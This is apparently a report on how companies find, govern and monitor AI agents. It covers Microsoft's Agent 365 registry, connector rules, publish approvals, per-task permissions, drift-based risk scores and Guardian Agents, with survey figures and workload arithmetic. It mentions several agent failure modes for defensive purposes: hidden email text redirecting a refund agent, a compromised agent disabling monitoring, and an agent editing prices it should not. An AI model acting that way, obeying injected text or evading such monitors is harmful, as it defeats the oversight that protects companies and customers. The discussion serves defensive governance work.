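The software review site G2 tested HubSpot's ready-made support agent with simulated customers. According to G2's *HubSpot Breeze Customer Agent*, the agent passed 18.5 of 50 tasks, or 37%, and scored 69% for complying with policy. With so few tasks, the true pass rate could be from about 24% to 50%. At least some tasks involved problems with G2's own website, so the agent might do better for a company with simpler rules or clearer help pages. G2 also warns that a passed task can still contain mistakes. A shop could run a similar test on its own refund policy, including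 some parcels that arrived in the first twelve days of a month.

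## Registries, publishing rules and risk scores: Microsoft's controls for agents across a company

A company with several hundred agents has to find out which ones exist before it can test them, and its security staff may never have met the people who built them. Microsoft's main product for this is Agent 365, which lists a company's agents and monitors what they do. Axios' *Microsoft debuts Agent 365 to manage the AI agent flood* (2025) describes it as a dashboard that also covers agents employees have made without permission.

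The basic controls, such as a list of agents and their owners, are available and worth having. Newer controls automatically restrict an agent when its behaviour looks risky, but most of these were still in preview or had no release date in autumn 2026.

### How many agents companies have, and how many they know about

Microsoft reports in *Cyber Pulse* that over 80% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, have active agents made with low-code or no-code tools. The figure comes from Microsoft's own usage records for Copilot Studio and a simpler tool, Agent Builder, over 28 days in November 2025.

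Telemetry is more reliable than opinion, but Microsoft counted an agent as active if it was in production and had either interacted with one user or run once by itself. A company with 100,000 employees would count even if only one of them had used one agent once. The figure shows that most very large companies have started using these agents, but not how much they rely on them.

*Cyber Pulse* also cites a survey of 1,725 data security leaders, which the research firm Hypothesis Group ran for Microsoft in July and August 2025. Only 47% said their organisations were putting in place security controls specific to generative AI. Microsoft's statement that 29% of employees have used unsanctioned agents for work comes from the same survey.

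Microsoft's press release headline, "Nearly one in three employees use unapproved AI agents at work", is based on answers from security leaders, who can only estimate what colleagues do without telling them. They may miss much of it, or overstate a problem that their department exists to prevent.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that publishes security guidance, ran another survey with Token Security, which sells software for managing the identities of machines and AI agents. In the survey report, *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026), 68% of organisations said they had high visibility into their agents. Yet 82% had found at least one agent or workflow in the past year that security or IT hadn't known about, and 65% had had a security incident involving an agent. All of these 65% reported some effect on the business, most often exposed data.

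If the same organisations answered all these questions, at least half both claimed high visibility and found an unknown agent, because 68% and 82% add up to 150%, which is 50 points more than 100%. By the same arithmetic, at least 33% claimed high visibility and had an incident. A company's confidence in its list of agents is therefore weak evidence that the list is complete.

The figures don't show whether better visibility prevents incidents. Out of 100 organisations, 68 would claim high visibility and 65 would have had an incident. If 33 of the incidents were among the 68, the incident rate would be 49% for organisations claiming high visibility and 100% for the rest. If all 65 were among the 68, the rates would be 96% and zero. The published percentages are consistent with both cases. Companies that search harder also find more unknown agents, so finding one can be a sign of closer monitoring.

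The Alliance's article gives no sample size. Token Security and Microsoft both benefit if readers think they need help finding their agents, although that doesn't make the figures wrong.

### From finding an agent to retiring it

A company can apply seven controls during an agent's life. Each lets someone see something they would have seen in an ordinary engineering release, but a maker can easily bypass any of them by accident.

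| Control | What someone can see again | How a maker ends up outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | That the agent exists | She builds it on a platform the company hasn't connected |
| Registered owner | Whom to call | She moves to another department and stays on the list |
| Separate test environment | How a change behaves before customers meet it | She edits the live agent because the fix is urgent |
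| Connector rules | Which systems an agent can combine | She uses a raw web request instead of a connector |
| Approval to publish | What the agent is for and who will use it | She gets approval, then adds a tool |
| Monitoring | What the agent does in use | Her agent makes a mistake that looks like normal work |
| Retirement | Which idle agents still have access | Her agent still runs every day, although nobody needs it |

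Administrators can connect Microsoft's Agent 365 to other companies' platforms, including Salesforce Agentforce, Google Vertex AI and Databricks, to find the agents there. Agent 365 lists those agents in its registry, with their owners and tools, and for some platforms it also records what each agent was asked and what it did. Separate software searches employees' computers for 60 types of agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

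The Alliance found unexpected agents most often in internal scripts, on language-model platforms, in business software with built-in automation, and in developers' own workflows. Agent 365 can cover some of these places. It would have trouble covering a script that nobody thinks of as an agent, or a copy of OpenClaw that an employee installs on a server she rents herself.

A registry entry helps only if the agent's owner knows she is responsible for it. *Cyber Pulse* describes a registry that also covers unsanctioned agents and lets administrators restrict or quarantine them. A company could ask owners twice a year to confirm that they are still responsible for their agents, and quarantine any agent whose owner doesn't reply. This would find the refund agent even after its owner, the customer-service manager, had changed departments.

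Separate environments let makers test agents without affecting real customers. The manager would build her refund agent in one environment with a dummy payment account, and someone would then copy the finished version to a second one with live connections. But in Microsoft's low-code suite, every employee can build in a shared default environment, so a maker who doesn't know about the other environments will start there.

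Connector rules work mainly by limiting combinations. Administrators sort connectors into business, non-business and blocked groups, and an agent can't use connectors from the first two groups together. This prevents a maker from building an agent that copies the customer database to a personal file-sharing account. The rule doesn't help if both connectors are in the business group, so an agent allowed to read customer records and send company email can still email those records to a stranger.

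An approval to publish goes out of date as soon as the maker changes the agent. A reviewer may approve an agent that looks up orders, and the maker may give it a refund tool a month later. The platform should therefore require a new approval when an agent gains a tool, a connection or a wider audience. Wording changes could usually be exempt, although Anthropic's instruction to Claude Code to be less wordy showed that they can do damage too.

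The Alliance points out that a company is unlikely to formally retire an agent it never formally registered. Lack of use is also an imperfect guide to which agents to retire, because an agent that prepares annual tax forms may be idle for eleven months and still be needed. The safest approach is to withdraw an unwanted agent's access, wait for complaints, and delete the agent only after saving its records.

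### Permissions for one task and a changing risk score

On 19 October 2026 Microsoft announced further controls that treat agents as potentially risky insiders. Lagonsin (2026) reports the company's reasoning in *Microsoft expands Project Perception to police AI agents*. Developers train advanced models to achieve outcomes, not to exercise an organisation's judgement, so an agent can do harm even if no attacker has compromised it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had argued nine days before the announcement that safeguards should sit outside the model. Lim and colleagues' banking agent, whose tools refused unverified changes, is good evidence for that principle.

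**Dynamic Permissions** give an agent only the access that one task needs and withdraw it when the task ends. Riley (2026) explains in *Microsoft targets the 'agentic insider' with new controls for rogue AI agents* that companywide limits also stop an agent from having more authority than the person it works for. If a customer emails about a lamp, the refund agent might get access to that one order and the right to refund it for a few minutes. Hidden text in the email could not then make the agent export the customer list, but it could still make the agent refund the lamp, because the task requires that right. The shop would therefore still need its £50 cap and its 30-day rule in the payment tool.

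The limit on authority depends on who counts as the person the agent works for. In the payroll example, the warehouse colleague asking the question can't get the sales director's salary if the agent works for him, but he can if it works for the finance manager who built it. When an email starts the refund agent at night, no employee is giving it orders.

Microsoft's Dynamic Agent Risk feature gives each agent a score and updates it continuously from identity, device, cloud and network records. The score rises when the agent's behaviour drifts from what its user or organisation intended. A second feature, Dynamic Conditional Access, then restricts the agent in steps. It might first limit the agent to read-only access. It can also narrow the data and network connections the agent can use, end temporary access early, or hold important actions until a person approves them. The strictest step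 is to isolate or stop the agent.

**Guardian Agents** are AI agents that investigate when another agent's score changes. They can recommend containing that agent or contain it themselves, under policies and approval rules set by people. They are part of Project Perception, the security system that Microsoft introduced in July 2026. An agent can also run in a sandbox that Microsoft calls an Execution Container. The monitoring runs outside the sandbox, so a compromised agent can't switch it off. This would have helped the platform that IBM tested, whose own monitoring trusted anything that came from inside.

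A score based on drift should work best when an agent does something unusual, such as contacting an unfamiliar address or reading thousands of records. It will probably do worse on mistakes that resemble ordinary work. The wrong refund for the £45 lamp looked like every correct refund that day. Tenable's travel agent set a price to zero with the same tool it used to change dates, so the score would have to account for which field changed.

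False alarms could be a bigger problem than missed failures. Suppose a company scores 400 agents once a day, and each time the score wrongly flags 1% of those working properly. That gives about 120 false alarms in a 30-day month. If three agents a month go wrong and the score catches them all, only about one alarm in 40 is real. A refund agent might well trigger a false alarm in January, when people return Christmas presents, and lose its permission to issue refunds in the busiest week of the year.

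If a person must check every alarm, the response may come too late. Microsoft (2026) compares two phishing campaigns, in which attackers trick people into giving up access. One from a year ago took about fourteen days, while a recent one grew from 10 targeted users to 3,000 in 85 minutes. These were attacks by outsiders, not agents drifting from their instructions, but a compromised agent could act just as quickly. A sensible compromise would be to let the software pause an agent's changes automatically, since the shop can still pay a delayed refund the next morning. A person would decide on a full shutdown, unless the agent can move large sums or reach very sensitive data.

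Microsoft also wants future controls to examine why an agent acts, including the model's reasoning. That could help distinguish a January rush from fraud, if the model's stated reasoning is accurate.

### What customers can use, and what it costs

Microsoft released some of these controls well before others.

| Control | Latest status, October or November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Agent 365 and its registry | Available since May 2026 |
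| Finding agents on employees' computers | Available on Windows, in preview on macOS |
| Agent IDs for agents on other companies' platforms | In preview, with the rollout due to finish in December |
| Temporary privileged access for agents | In preview |
| Dynamic Agent Risk | In preview since 17 November |
| Dynamic Conditional Access | Announced in October without a release date |
| Dynamic Permissions | Announced in October without a release date |
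| Guardian Agents and their playbooks | Announced in October without a release date |

The October entries come from Digital Matters' *Microsoft's Agent Risk Controls Treat AI Agents as Insiders* (2026), which also cites a GeekWire report that the new risk controls were then in private preview. The entry on temporary access comes from Microsoft (2026), which extended an existing feature to AI agents. That feature gives an account powerful rights only for a limited time, which is similar to the idea behind Dynamic Permissions.

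Project Perception itself left preview in November. Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Takes Perception Agentic Security Platform Out of Preview*, lists five agents as generally available: four "blue team" agents, which defend a company's systems, and a Recon Agent. This release does not mean that customers also have the Guardian Agents.

The advanced controls require an expensive licence. Microsoft's *Plan your Ignite agenda* (2026) describes them as building on Microsoft 365 E7, a plan for large organisations that includes Agent 365. Digital Matters, a small independent blog, gives the price as $99 per user per month. At that price, licensing 200 employees would cost $237,600 a year. The blog says customers can instead buy Agent 365 separately and combine it with a version of Microsoft's Defender security software. It also reports that cheaper Microsoft 365 Business plans include the basic registry,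 so the refund shop could at least list its agents without paying more.

Lagonsin's account of the October controls contains no measured results. An independent test would need agents with known faults, such as Tenable's travel agent, alongside ordinary agents during a busy season. It should measure how many faulty agents the risk score identifies, how long containment takes and how many harmless agents lose access. A company with preview access could run a small version of this test before letting the software restrict anything.

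### Reviewing 400 changed agents a month

Risk scores help monitor agents that are already live. Someone still has to spend time deciding how carefully to check each change before it goes live.

Suppose a company's makers change 400 agents every month, and a proper review of each takes four hours. The reviews take 1,600 hours, or nearly eleven full-time staff at 150 hours a month each. If the reviewers instead check the riskiest 40 fully and spend ten minutes on each of the other 360, they need

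40 × 4 + 360 × 1/6 = 220 hours,

which is about one and a half people.

PayPal's workflow language saved 6.5 hours per change, and a four-hour review would leave 2.5 of them. Over 400 changes, the company would save 2,600 hours and spend either 1,600 or 220 of them on review. PayPal's figure covers one team of engineers, though, and a maker who edits an instruction in a form may save much less. The savings and the review work also fall to different teams, so 2,000 hours saved in a sales department don't automatically give the security team more time for review.

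The plan with fewer full reviews depends on putting agents in the right group. Suppose 20 of the 400 changed agents have a serious flaw, a full review finds 90% of such flaws, and a ten-minute check finds 20%. If the company fully reviewed all 400 agents, it would expect to find 18 of the flawed ones and miss 2. If it fully reviewed only 40 and gave the rest the ten-minute check, the number it found would depend on how many of the flawed agents were among the 40.

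| Flawed agents in the high-risk group | Flaws found | Flaws missed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 2 |
| 10 | 11 | 9 |
| 2, about what a random choice would give | 5.4 | 14.6 |

Sorting the agents perfectly saves the company 1,380 hours and misses no additional flaws. If the company puts half the flawed agents in the wrong group, it saves the same number of hours but misses seven more flaws. Missing them may be acceptable if the seven agents look up school calendars, but not if one of them reads payroll data.

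It is better to sort agents by what their tools and the account behind them allow than by the maker's description or the size of a change, which can easily lead companies to sort them wrongly. Raising the refund limit from £50 to £500 adds only one character. Tenable's agent fitted the harmless-sounding description "Helps customers change their travel dates", but it could also edit prices. An agent should go into the high-risk group if it can spend money, change important records, send data outside the company, or let people reach information they couldn't otherwise open. Software can check most of this from the agent's settings every time someone changes it.

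Reviewers can also test the sorting by fully reviewing 20 randomly chosen agents from the low-risk group each month, which raises the total from 220 hours to about 297. In the middle case above, where the low-risk group contains ten flawed agents, they would have roughly a 40% chance of finding at least one in the first month and a 95% chance within six months. The company could then work out why that agent was in the wrong group and correct the sorting rule for all the others.

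### Queues, unlisted agents and the seller's interest

Approval queues can drive makers away from the approved tools. Suppose the company chose to review everything fully but hired only ten reviewers, who together can work 1,500 hours a month. They would fall behind by 25 reviews every month, and after a year 300 changes would be waiting. A manager who needs to correct a refund rule before the weekend might use her personal account to copy the job to an outside service, where nobody would review it.

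Neither survey shows how often this happens, because neither reports why employees used unapproved agents. But the incentive is clear. The Alliance advises companies not to shut down the places where unknown agents appear, because useful agents appear there too. *Cyber Pulse* recommends offering secure alternatives while blocking unauthorised apps. For this to work, the approved route has to be fast. A company could let makers publish without review if an agent reads only public documents and only the maker's own team can use it. Ten-minute checks for most of the remaining agents would keep the queue short.

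Microsoft's commercial interest is harder to deal with, because it sells both the builder that lets an employee create an agent in minutes and the licences for finding and restricting those agents. Safer defaults in the builder, such as a block on maker credentials, would reduce the need for some of the later controls.

There is also a good argument for Microsoft supplying these controls itself. The company that runs a builder has the most complete records of what happens in it, and an outside supplier would struggle to stop a Copilot Studio agent halfway through a task. Customers can reasonably use Microsoft's controls and still ask someone else to test them. They should also ask which protections come with the builder before paying for more.

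The Alliance recommends an approach that doesn't depend on one supplier's registry. It assumes that people will create agents all over the company and that no single review board or control point can cover them. Every new agent would therefore need an owner, a stated purpose and a review of its permissions, whichever tool its maker used. Security staff would start from the places where agents could appear rather than from a list of approved agents.

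This takes more staff time than connecting platforms to Agent 365, and it depends on people following the process. A company could make it less dependent on makers by registering agents at the systems they need. Any agent that pays refunds needs access to the payment service, so the person who manages that service could refuse to issue a new key until someone names the agent and its owner. This would work equally well for agents made in Copilot Studio, HubSpot or OpenClaw, but it would miss an agent that used the manager's existing sign-in.
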